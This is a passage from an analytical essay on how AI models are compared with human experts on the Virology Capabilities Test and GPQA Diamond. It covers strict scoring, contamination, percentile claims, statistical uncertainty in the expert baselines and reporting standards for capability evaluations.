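The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is good evidence that the scoring matters a lot. Biologists answered questions in areas they knew, about methods that every molecular biology laboratory uses, and got about a third right. Their laboratories could not function if they failed at two-thirds of their routine work. Some of the questions may be much harder than the methods they concern, but biologists also score zero on a question if they misjudge a single statement in it.

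Model scores are another hint that the answer format made the test harder. The virologists had to select every correct statement, but SecureBio designed the VCT so that its questions can also be asked with a single correct option, or as open questions that a grader marks against a rubric. According to Ho and Berg, models did better in both of these other formats, so a model's score in either one shouldn't be compared with the virologists' 22.1%. It is unknown how much better the virologists would have done with a single option to pick.

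A measure of near misses would help explain the virologists' score. Zhang and colleagues computed one, called edit distance, for the novices in their study. It counts the statements a person would have to add or remove to match the key. In the invented baking question, where statements 1, 2 and 3 are correct, the baker who selects 1 and 2 is one step away. Someone who selects only 5 is four steps away, because they would have to remove one statement and add three. If most of the virologists' wrong answers were one step away, strict scoring would mostly explain the 22% score.

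Scoring can't explain why virologists did about ten points worse than the biologists on the routine test, since the rule was the same. The obvious suspect is the images, which the sister tests don't have. But experts also scored only 21.1% on the text-only part of the VCT's second edition, so reading pictures of cells and gels doesn't seem to be the main problem. More difficult questions are a better explanation. World-Class Biology shows that difficulty can do this without any statements to select: biologists with PhD-level training averaged below 14% when writing free-form answers. (Its graders use a rubric of points that an answer must and must not contain, which is strict in its own way.)

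Experts scored 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers much the same activities as the VCT, including virus isolation, tissue culture and troubleshooting. So virology as a subject doesn't explain the 22% score on the VCT. Perhaps it is easier to match questions to experts by the pathogen they work on than by the methods they declare. The two tests also used different panels, each with a few dozen people or fewer, so part of the nine-point gap may be chance.

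Local habits are the hardest to measure, and they could lower scores substantially under exact matching. Suppose that every question includes two statements on which laboratories are evenly split. A virologist who judges everything else correctly and follows their own laboratory's custom on those two will match the key a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Their score would be close to 22% even though they had made no mistakes.

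The questions can't all have answers that depend on the writer's own habits, because then a model that didn't know those habits couldn't average much above 25%. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 matched the key on 52.0% of the questions. If the virologists' subsets were typical of the whole test, and if the model hadn't seen the key in training, at least 30 (52 − 22) of the roughly 78 points the virologists missed were on questions that someone outside the writer's laboratory could work out. Keys that reflect the writer's habits can therefore account for at most 48 of those points. The true figure is probably much lower, since models also miss questions because they are hard.

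But local habits can also affect the person answering. The answer key may record what most laboratories do, while the virologist works in one that does something else. Some of the 30 points could come from such differences, and whether those answers are errors depends on whether the unusual practice works.

The evidence suggests that strict scoring is the main reason the figure is low and that difficult questions explain much of the rest. Disagreements over practice also contribute, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The GPQA team had an easy way to measure such disagreement, by reading what validators wrote after seeing the answer. Doing the same with the VCT's test-takers would separate the virologists who accept that they missed the answer from those who say they do it differently in practice.

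### The second edition

SecureBio was still using the 322-question edition when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. VCT-V2, which followed in July, has fewer questions with images (172, down from 221) but more text-only questions (107, up from 101). As well as deleting questions, SecureBio must have added at least six text-only ones, either by writing new questions or by reworking image questions so that they no longer need the picture.

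Reflection AI's report doesn't explain why SecureBio made the changes. A sensible reason would be to remove questions with disputed answer keys, since models consistently disagreed with the experts in some cases, but this is a guess.

The report's human reference of 21.1% is a separate figure from the 22.1%, not a misprint of it. Reflection AI tested its model Beam only on the new edition's 107 text-only questions, so it needed the experts' score on those questions. It isn't clear whether virologists took the new edition or SecureBio recalculated the score from answers it already had. If SecureBio recalculated it, the 21.1% would be based on fewer answers than the 22.1%, since less than a third of the original questions were text-only.

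Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT-V2, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the whole first edition, where more than two-thirds of the questions require interpreting images. These matching scores are not directly comparable because the models answered different sets of questions.

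## Why do models pass these human scores so easily?

Language models had been beating the human score on the VCT for about a year by the time SecureBio measured it. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist. Models passed the experts on GPQA a little later. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, which wrongly credits OpenAI with releasing GPQA. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored the PhDs the company had recruited.

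The table compares scores on the two tests. The VCT scores come from SecureBio, the latest from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The GPQA Diamond scores come from Vals AI, except for GPT-4's score, OpenAI's own figure for o1, and Artificial Analysis' figure for GPT-6 Astra. Dates are model release dates, except for GPT-4's, which is the date of GPQA's release.

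| Date | Model | VCT | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Human experts, average | 22.1% | 69.7% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 39% |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | above the median virologist | 58.3% (a later version) |
| September 2024 | o1 | – | 77.3% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 59.3% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
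| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | above every virologist tested | 95.5% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% (pre-release version) | 93.2% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 95.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | 96.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied for the top score on SecureBio's VCT chart. Astra's score, which leaves out questions it refused to answer, is almost three times the virologists' average, but it still gets about four in ten questions wrong. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist tested even though it missed 48% of the questions.

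A model's score also depends on who runs the test and how. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%, four points below OpenAI's figure. It measured GPT-5.1 at 86.6%, while the UK government's documentation page lists 65.2% for the same model. The 21-point gap probably comes from differences in how much the model reasoned before answering. In Vals AI's runs, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 65.2% without reasoning and 84.3% with it.

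Surprisingly, models beat the experts on the VCT before they did on GPQA Diamond, although the VCT is much harder judging by the human scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored three-quarters of the virologists on the VCT while still scoring ten points below OpenAI's PhDs on GPQA Diamond.

Reasoning explains part of why models pass the human scores. One GPQA question that Vals AI prints gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, so the solver has to calculate that uncertainty from the lifetime and then find the one option that exceeds it. A model that writes out these steps is less likely to make a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below the human score without reasoning (67.4%) and above it with reasoning (75.3%). SecureBio points out that models were already ahead on the VCT before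 reasoning models arrived in the autumn of 2024, so something else gave them the lead there.

### What a doubled VCT score means

Exact-match scoring makes modest differences look large. If a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is *p*⁶.

For the virologists, *p*⁶ = 0.221, so *p* is about 78%. For o3, *p*⁶ = 0.438, so *p* is about 87%. o3 therefore doubled the virologists' score by being nine percentage points better on each statement. On average, the virologists misjudge 1.3 of the six statements and o3 misjudges 0.8.

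| Statements per question | Virologists (22.1%) | o3 (43.8%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (61%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% | 88% |
| 6 | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% | 95% |

Random guessing gets half of the statements right, so the 78% needs correcting for guessing, just as a GPQA score does. A virologist who knows 56% of the statements and guesses the rest will judge 78% correctly. By the same reasoning, GPQA's experts knew the answers to 53% of its questions, if every question there is sound. On these assumptions, experts who score 22% on the virology test and experts who score 65% on GPQA could know about the same share of what they are asked.

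The assumption of independence is weak because all six statements concern one failed experiment, so a virologist who misreads the experiment will probably get several of them wrong. In the extreme case, a person either understands the scenario and judges every statement correctly, or doesn't understand it and guesses at random. The virologists would then understand about 21% of the scenarios and o3 about 43%. Their accuracy per statement would be 60% and 71%, and o3's doubled score would correctly indicate that it understands twice as many of the scenarios.

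Errors could also be spread across questions more evenly than chance would predict. If each question contains one misleading statement, and every wrong answer comes from misjudging only that statement, then the virologists judge 87% of statements correctly and o3 judges 91%, a gap of less than four points.

I'd guess that the errors are partly clumped, because statements about the same scenario tend to be missed together, but many can still be judged on their own. SecureBio could settle this by publishing how many statements the virologists and the models got right. Until then, "twice as good as virologists" fairly describes o3's score, but it is doubtful that o3 knows twice as much.

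### One specialist against the whole field

The scoring rule magnifies the models' lead but can't create one, so something else must explain why the models judge the statements better.

SecureBio thinks models pass these scores because of "the wisdom of the crowd". Their training text contains much of what virologists agree on, and the answer keys record that agreement. From papers, patents and online forums, a model gets something like what it would learn by talking to hundreds of specialists.

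Breadth of experience can greatly increase the chance of recognising a problem. Suppose that one virologist in five has run into a particular mishap. A virologist working alone has a 20% chance of recognising it, while the chance that at least one of ten colleagues recognises it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If one of them has described the mishap in a methods section or on a forum, the description may have entered the training data of every later model.

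The person taking the VCT is in the opposite position, working out alone and against the clock what somebody else learned the hard way.

If breadth is the explanation, models should have their biggest lead where knowledge is rarest. SecureBio's other tests fit this well. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine methods, while World-Class Biology covers knowledge that SecureBio says only a handful of experts have. Biologists scored 32.5% on the routine test and less than 14% on the rare knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and 53.2%, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% and 68%. The two tests have different scoring rules, so rarity alone doesn't explain the drops in score, but the rules changed in the same way for humans and models.

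Both tests used outsiders with a search engine to screen the questions. This probably helped the models too, because they don't have to search for material they were trained on. A person who doesn't know the name of a problem can hardly search for it, and one who does may give up before finding the answer deep in a long patent.

The filters removed questions that people could answer by looking things up, but not those whose answers a model could have absorbed in training. For example, GPT-4 already scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, above the 34% scored by skilled non-experts.

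*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models on eight tests, and its results support the idea that the models were relying on what they had already learned. Without using any tools, the best models beat the expert baselines on GPQA's biology questions and on the text-only part of the VCT, where the virologists had internet access.

SecureBio's explanation is still only an interpretation. If it is right, models should do well on mishaps that many people have written about and badly on tricks known only within one laboratory. Someone could test this by sorting the VCT's questions by how much published text bears on each, then checking whether the models' lead over the virologists shrinks when there is less text.

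### Have the models seen the answers?

Models may also score well because of contamination, which means that a test's questions and answers were in their training data. A contaminated model can choose the right answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question without working through the chemistry.

GPQA questions can end up in models' training data because the benchmark is public. Vals AI's page, for example, prints five of them with worked answers. Developers can try to filter out such pages, but they can easily miss copies and paraphrases.

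Suppose a model is no better than OpenAI's PhDs, who scored 69.7%, but has memorised a share *m* of the answers, chosen at random. Its score will be *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.697. To reach o1's 77.3%, *m* has to be 25%, or about 50 of the 198 questions. To reach GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, *m* has to be 88%, or about 174 questions. Contamination could plausibly have lifted a model above the human score in 2024, but it could explain the whole of the present lead only if a model had memorised nearly the entire test.

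The VCT's two private sister tests are better evidence. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on both. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it scored 64.7%, while the experts averaged 31.0%. A private test can still leak, since testers send the questions to a developer's servers each time they test a model. But leaks would be unlikely to produce about the same twofold lead on several tests with different histories.

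The VCT's second edition at least weakens another explanation, that models find the right answers through clues unrelated to the subject. Multiple-choice questions often contain such clues. The correct statements might be longer, for instance, or more carefully qualified. SecureBio calls the second edition "more shortcut-resistant", and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both editions. If the model had depended heavily on such clues, its score should have dropped. World-Class Biology has no statements to choose from, and models beat the human scores by a wider margin there.

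Some newer tests are designed to reveal or prevent contamination. OpenAI has published 160 FrontierScience questions and, The Decoder reports, is keeping others back. A model that does much better on the published questions than on equally hard unpublished ones has probably seen the published ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a stricter test, Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet made them public, so models could not have memorised them. With only 21 results, one lucky prediction noticeably changes a model's score.

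GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA. On FrontierScience, it scored 77% on olympiad-style problems and 25% on research problems. Harder questions are enough to explain most of the drop, even without contamination. OpenAI says that each research problem should take at least three to five hours.

Contamination has probably added some points to GPQA scores, most likely near the top, where one question is worth half a point. I don't think it can be the main reason models pass expert scores, because they also pass them on tests whose answers are much harder to find.

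### Which humans should a model have to beat?

"Above the experts" usually means above the average expert, and comparing models with different humans would change the date when they passed. On the VCT, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the median virologist in February 2024. According to SecureBio, the first model to outscore all the virologists tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. These dates are two years apart, even before allowing for luck in the best virologist's score, which the next section discusses.

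A group of experts is an even more demanding comparison. Suppose three experts vote on the answer to a GPQA question. Each has a 65% chance of answering correctly, they err independently, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

- All three are right on 0.65³ = 27.5% of the questions.
- Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 44.4%.
- One is right and the other two pick different wrong answers on 3 × 0.65 × 0.35² × ⅔ = 15.9%.

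A strict majority is right in the first two cases, which gives 72%. If the group breaks three-way ties at random, it is also right a third of the time in the last case, which raises its accuracy to 77%.

The same calculation for three people as accurate as OpenAI's recruits (69.7% each) gives 78% by strict majority, or 82% with ties broken at random. Both are above the 77.3% scored by o1, the first model to beat PhDs on GPQA Diamond. If the experts' errors were independent, three of them voting would have outscored o1, but not o3, which scored 84.1% seven months later.

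Real groups gain less from voting because experts with similar training make similar mistakes. If all three experts always gave the same answer, voting would add nothing. Faulty questions also limit the gain, because voting doesn't help experts match a wrong answer key. If 26% of the original questions are faulty, as in the more pessimistic case discussed earlier, and experts score 79% on the rest, three experts voting together would reach about 74% instead of 77%.

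On the VCT, a group could gain much more. Suppose three virologists voted on each statement in the earlier six-statement question. If each were right 78% of the time, the majority would be right 87% of the time, and the group would get all six statements right on about 44% of the questions, which matches o3's score. Five virologists would reach about 62%, roughly where GPT-6.2 Astra is now. If SecureBio is right that models reproduce the wisdom of a crowd, this calculation suggests that the crowd is quite small.

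The result depends on errors being independent from one statement to the next. If a virologist either understands a scenario or guesses, voting doesn't help, because usually at most one of the three understands and the other two can outvote that person by chance. The group then scores about 19%, slightly worse than one virologist alone. But if the one who understands can persuade the other two, the group gets about half of the questions right. People in laboratories discuss problems far more than they vote on them, so a fair test of a group would let its members talk.

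The average individual expert is still the right comparison for some purposes. Someone deciding whether to ask a model or a colleague wants to know how the model compares with one colleague. The same applies to a safety team worried about people who have no specialist to ask. In both cases, the score of a group of five virologists is irrelevant because no such group is available.

I find the reply convincing for those purposes, with one reservation. People ask around for a specialist who has dealt with their problem before, rather than picking one at random. Every VCT question has at least one such specialist, the virologist who wrote it, who would presumably answer it correctly. Someone with good connections can therefore do better than the 22% suggests, while someone with none can't get even 22%, so the model's advantage is largest for people outside the profession. A claim that models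 surpass virology as a field should be tested against virologists who can find and consult one another, which SecureBio's baseline excluded by design.

### A format that has run out

GPQA no longer shows which models are ahead. Of the 138 entries in Vals AI's table, 96, including some of the cheapest models, score above the 69.7% that OpenAI's PhDs scored. The top 26 entries are within about five points of one another.

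Developers were still using GPQA to compete in December 2025. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compared five models' developer-reported scores, which ranged from 87% to 93.8%. GPT-6.2 came out eleven months later, and the nine benchmarks that the blogger thezvi listed from OpenAI's launch charts in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* did not include GPQA.

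The VCT has more room to measure further progress. Models passed its human score long ago, but the best of them still miss about 39% of the questions. How much of that 39% models can still gain depends on how many of the answer keys are correct.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) presents GPQA as representative of an approach to benchmark design that no longer works: writing text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts can solve within hours and models can't. Epoch AI argues that test makers now have to give up at least one of these features, but that giving up any of them still leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks.

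Models still have difficulty with images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which seems to take people well under half an hour. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, the leading model in November scored 64%, even with tools for inspecting the images.

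Adding images to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make experts outscore models. Most VCT questions include an image, and models still outscored the virologists. Longer tasks may not stay hard for models either. Epoch AI mentions a test of keeping track of a very long input, on which earlier models had scored below 40% and Claude Mythos reached 80%.

Dropping easy grading means relying on people who already judge such work for a living. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked models' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Epoch AI's remaining option is to drop the requirement that experts can do the task. Its own FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so the expert score starts at zero, but a computer can check a proposed solution.

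## How precise are the human scores, and what does "better than 94% of virologists" mean?

The human scores of 69.7% and 22.1% are estimates, though the comparisons so far have treated them as exact. Other experts, or the same experts on other questions, would have scored differently. When OpenAI's o1 became the first model to outscore the PhDs on GPQA Diamond, its lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Today's leads are far too large to be explained by chance, but a claim such as "better than 94% of virologists" still depends on probably a few dozen people, each of whom answered only part of the test.

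### Where the uncertainty comes from

A human score depends partly on which people and which questions happen to be chosen. A panel of ten might happen to include two unusually good chemists, and the questions might happen to suit them. Using four times as many people and questions halves this kind of error.

Testing more experts doesn't correct for who agrees to take part or how hard they try. If the best virologists are too busy to take a test, a panel of 400 will miss them just as a panel of 40 would. Effort depends partly on pay. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the novices who took their written tests by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. They reason that this gave the novices little incentive to cheat, but it also gave them little incentive to try hard.

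Zhang and colleagues plot the average of the top 50% of each group beside the group's overall average, which is one way to allow for half-hearted test-takers. But selecting the top half also selects for luck. Suppose every virologist on a panel answers ten questions and has a 22% chance of getting each one right. The top half will average about 32%, even though all the virologists are equally skilled.

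The human scores also depend on working conditions. The virologists worked alone, and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant from March 2025 to measure how a group of experts does on the same test.

A model's score also varies, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers run it repeatedly. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on the VCT and reported 52.0% ± 0.3%. An error that small can only reflect how much the average would change if SecureBio repeated the test on the same 322 questions. The score could easily differ by two or three points on 322 other questions of the same kind.

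A thousand more runs of the model would shrink the 0.3 uncertainty almost to nothing, but they wouldn't make the virologists' 22.1% any more certain. SecureBio can't retest the virologists on the same questions either, because people remember questions they have already seen.

### Was o1's lead over the PhDs real?

OpenAI's announcement gives no error bar for its experts, so readers have to work one out. A score of 69.7% is what 138 correct answers out of 198 come to, which fits the simplest assumption, that OpenAI collected one expert answer to each Diamond question. (The fit is weak evidence, because about one in five percentages with one decimal place is a possible score out of 198.) The standard error, a measure of how far luck typically moves a score, is then

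√(0.697 × 0.303 / 198) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives about 63% to 76%.

o1's 77.3% lies just above that range, but it has a standard error of its own, about 3.0 points. The two errors combine to √(3.3² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.4 points. Dividing o1's lead of 7.6 points by 4.4 gives a *z* of about 1.7. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when *z* exceeds 1.96, meaning that luck alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. Two equally good test-takers would differ by 7.6 points or more about one time in twelve.

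The comparison was too small to establish whether o1 was better than the PhDs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that the number of items in a test determines the smallest difference it can detect. If o1's true lead was 7.6 points, a comparison on 198 questions would find it significant only about 40% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 525 questions, more than the 448 in all of GPQA.

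The interval of 63% to 76% is probably too narrow. It treats the 198 answers as independent, but each expert presumably answered a batch, so one weak expert could have answered several questions wrong. If ten experts answered about twenty questions each, and their true accuracies typically differed from the group's average by ten points, the standard error would rise to 4.5 points, the interval would widen to about 61% to 78%, and *z* would drop to 1.4.

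A paired test could give a different answer. o1 and the experts answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one may be hard for the other, but the calculation above treats their totals as independent. A paired test uses only the disagreements, meaning the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. o1 answered 153 questions correctly and the experts 138, a lead of 15. In McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, *z* is that lead divided by the square root of the number of disagreements.

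If the errors of o1 and the experts were unrelated, they would disagree on about 78 questions, and *z* would again be 1.7. If they mostly missed the same questions and disagreed on only 45, *z* would be 2.2 and the lead would be significant. If they tended to miss different questions and disagreed on 95, *z* would fall to 1.5. The lead would be significant with up to 57 disagreements. OpenAI published only totals, so outsiders can't count the disagreements.

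Small differences between model and human scores are equally doubtful whether the model is ahead or behind. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that developers reported with its own measurements, which have standard errors of roughly two to three points. Llama 4 Maverick's developer reported 69.8%, a tenth of a point above the PhDs' score, while Epoch AI measured 67%, nearly three points below it. Epoch AI found the two model scores statistically compatible. That test only had to account for error in the model's score, and a comparison with the PhDs would also have to include the error in theirs.

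The current leaders' advantage over the PhDs is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is 26.6 points above the PhDs' score, which gives a *z* of about 7.5, or 5.7 with the wider error for ten experts. Different recruits, more time or stronger incentives might narrow the gap, and the standard error doesn't account for those effects.

### Physics supplied the lead

OpenAI also reported o1's score in each subject. Other scores in the same announcement show how many questions each subject had. For these, OpenAI had each model answer every question 64 times and took the majority answer. In biology, three models scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which match 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. The physics and chemistry scores likewise fit 86 and 93 questions.

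| Subject | Questions | o1's score | 95% interval | o1's lead if experts scored 69.7% in every subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 92.8% | 87–98% | 20 questions |
| Chemistry | 93 | 64.7% | 55–74% | −5 questions |
| Biology | 19 | 69.2% | 48–90% | 0 questions |

If the experts did equally well in all three subjects, as assumed in the last column, o1's lead in physics was larger than its overall lead of 15 questions, and it was slightly behind in chemistry. The experts' scores probably differed by subject, though. If the chemists scored 60%, for example, o1 beat them too. OpenAI gave no expert scores by subject, so its results support the claim that o1 outscored the PhDs on average, but not that it outscored the chemists or the biologists.

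The biology figure is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, because it comes from 19 questions, each worth more than five percentage points. With majority-vote scoring, the earlier and generally weaker o1-preview scored 73.7% in biology and o1 scored 68.4%, a difference of one question.

o1's ordinary biology score of 69.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 19, so OpenAI must have averaged it over repeated attempts. Averaging removes some of the luck on o1's side and could lift the overall *z* from 1.7 to perhaps 1.8 or 1.9. The experts' side stays as it was.

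### From a score to a percentile

SecureBio states that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists. This figure is a percentile, the share of virologists who scored lower than the model on the same questions. SecureBio compares each virologist with the model on a tailored subset of questions matched to that person's expertise.

Here is an invented panel of four:

| Virologist | Virologist's score | Model's score on the same questions | Higher score |
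|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Model |
| B | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | Model |
| C | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Virologist |
| D | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Model |

The model beats three of the four virologists, so it is at the 75th percentile. Each row is a fair comparison because the model and the virologist answered the same questions. If C's speciality has easier questions than B's, the model also gets those easier questions when it is compared with C.

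The more familiar comparison, o3's 43.8% against the virologists' 22.1%, is less fair. o3 answered all 322 questions, while the virologists' average covers only the questions SecureBio assigned them. A question assigned to ten virologists counts ten times in that average, and an unassigned question doesn't count. If many virologists declared expertise in common methods, and questions on those methods are easier than the rest, then 22.1% is higher than virologists would have scored on an even spread of questions. The bias could equally run the other way. A fairer comparison would use o3's average over the same subsets, but SecureBio's account doesn't give it, so "twice the virologists' score" is only a rough description.

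A model's score on the whole test doesn't determine its percentile, and o1 is an example. AI Frontiers puts it in the 89th percentile. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), a review of AI developers' safety reports, gives its score on the whole test as 35%. The last column of the table converts the percentiles into numbers of people, using the panel size of 36 inferred earlier from the published percentages.

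| Model | Score on the whole VCT | Virologists beaten | Out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% | 27 |
| o1 | 35% | 89% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 29 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% | 36 |

o1 beat more virologists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, despite a lower score on the whole test. It may have done better on the questions that SecureBio assigned most often, or it may have edged past three people to whom Gemini narrowly lost. A percentile counts a win by one question the same as a win by ten.

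### How coarse the scale is

OpenAI's o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists, or 94%. Each virologist accounts for 2.8 percentage points, so the six-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from two people. If SecureBio had recruited another 36 virologists from the same pool, o3 might have beaten 30 of them or all of them. The 95% interval for 34 out of 36 runs from 81% to 99%. With the same proportion on a panel of 72, it would run from 86% to 98%.

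"Better than 100% of virologists" has the same limitation. A model that beats all 36 people on a panel could still lose to as many as 8% of similar virologists, at 95% confidence.

The pairs in the table also allow a rough estimate of how precise the 22.1% is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat three-quarters of the panel, so about a quarter of the virologists presumably scored higher than that. By the same reasoning, about 6% scored above o3's 43.8%. If the scores follow a bell curve around 22.1%, the first pair implies a standard deviation of 17 points and the second implies 14. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the average of 36 people has a standard error of 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 27% for the virologists' score, below the score of every model in the table.

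A good part of that spread between virologists could be luck. If they were all equally able, each with a 22% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 13 points. The percentile ranks the model against the virologists' test scores, which are a noisy measure of their ability.

Noise in the human scores can make a strong model look weaker than it is. If all the virologists were equally good, a model with twice their accuracy would be better than every one of them. But a few would still outscore it by luck on a short list of questions, putting it at the 90th or 95th percentile.

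Luck matters most for claims about beating every expert, since they depend on the top expert's score. On a panel of 36 equally able virologists answering ten questions each, the chance that at least one gets half or more right is above 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model to outscore everyone on the VCT panel in February 2026, but that date depended partly on how lucky the best virologist had been. A panel of 100 would probably have included someone luckier, and models would have taken longer to outscore everyone on it.

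The expert who answered only two questions on World-Class Biology is an extreme case. SecureBio's text places GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on that test, but a figure caption lists this expert as an exception. An expert with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least one of two right about a quarter of the time, and so score at least 50%, close to GPT-5.5's average of 53.2%.

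It is reasonable to ignore a result based on only two questions, but the tester should set the minimum number of questions before seeing who wins. Otherwise, the tester can always find a reason to exclude the last person keeping the figure below 100%.

### The average expert and the median expert

The median virologist has the middle score on the panel. On a hard test, that score is usually below the average, because scores can't fall below zero but a few strong people can score far above the rest and raise the average. If five virologists score 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 55%, their median is 15% and their average is 22%. A model that scores 20% on each virologist's questions beats three of the five, including the median virologist, but scores below the average.

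Models therefore tend to pass the median first, so a writer who wants an early date can choose the median. Cai describes GPT-4o as matching the median virologist. In AI Frontiers' figures, it beat 53% of the virologists, which would be 19 out of 36. If the results on two close subsets had gone the other way, it would have beaten 17, fewer than half.

Reports often give whichever figure is available, and Reflection AI uses medians for two of SecureBio's tests and a mean for another. On the routine molecular biology test, it reports that Beam scored 15.5 points above the 33% reference. That reference is above the median, so Beam leads the median expert by more than 15.5 points, though the exact lead is unknown.

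An average score also depends on whether the tester gives equal weight to each person or to each answer. If each person counts equally, an expert who answered two questions has as much influence as one who answered thirty. The virologists who answered the most questions dominate the average if each answer counts equally. Either method is defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester used.

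### What a report should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Two of its authors work at SecureBio. For a human baseline, it asks developers to state:

- how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group
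- the human score with a measure of its uncertainty, and any difference between the human and the model test, such as giving people only questions in their own field
- how much time and which resources people had, how the testers motivated them, and how long they actually spent on a typical question.

The developer has to include this information in its own report even if someone else ran the human test. Otherwise, readers have to piece together the baseline from several documents to check a claim, as with the size of the VCT panel.

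The standard includes an invented example of good reporting, in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Even in this ideal report, the interval is about 20 points wide. The experts in the example earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, because underpaid experts may do badly and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which they had all helped to write. All three developers had used a version of the VCT. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for the model but no human scores. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model outperforms the human experts.

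Reed and colleagues then added the missing expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. For the VCT, though, the chart compares a model that picked one correct option with virologists who had to find every correct statement, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% by picking one option. When SecureBio tested them in the virologists' format, they scored 35% and 44%, an improvement from o1 to o3 that the easier format had hidden.

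The three reports appeared before the standard did, so they couldn't have followed it. Reflection AI's report on Beam came out in November 2026, more than a year after the standard. It gives human reference scores for all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and for two of them explains that experts answered only questions matched to their expertise. It doesn't say how many experts there were, how long they had or how uncertain their scores are. Reflection AI ran each model three times on every test, which makes only the models' scores more precise.

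*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting framework, adds a request for testers to explain how they chose their sample size and what size of difference it can detect. This would have helped with o1. If OpenAI collected one expert answer per question, the smallest difference its sample could detect was about 12 points, well above the 7.6 by which o1 beat the PhDs.

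## Do the scores separate experts from novices, and do they predict practical ability?

Experts outscore novices by a wide margin on both GPQA and the VCT, so the tests measure something specialists have and others lack. Whether a high score predicts what a person or a model can do in a laboratory is much less clear. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on one set of maths problems, because the broader ability determines whether it can file their taxes.

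### Experts and novices on the same tests

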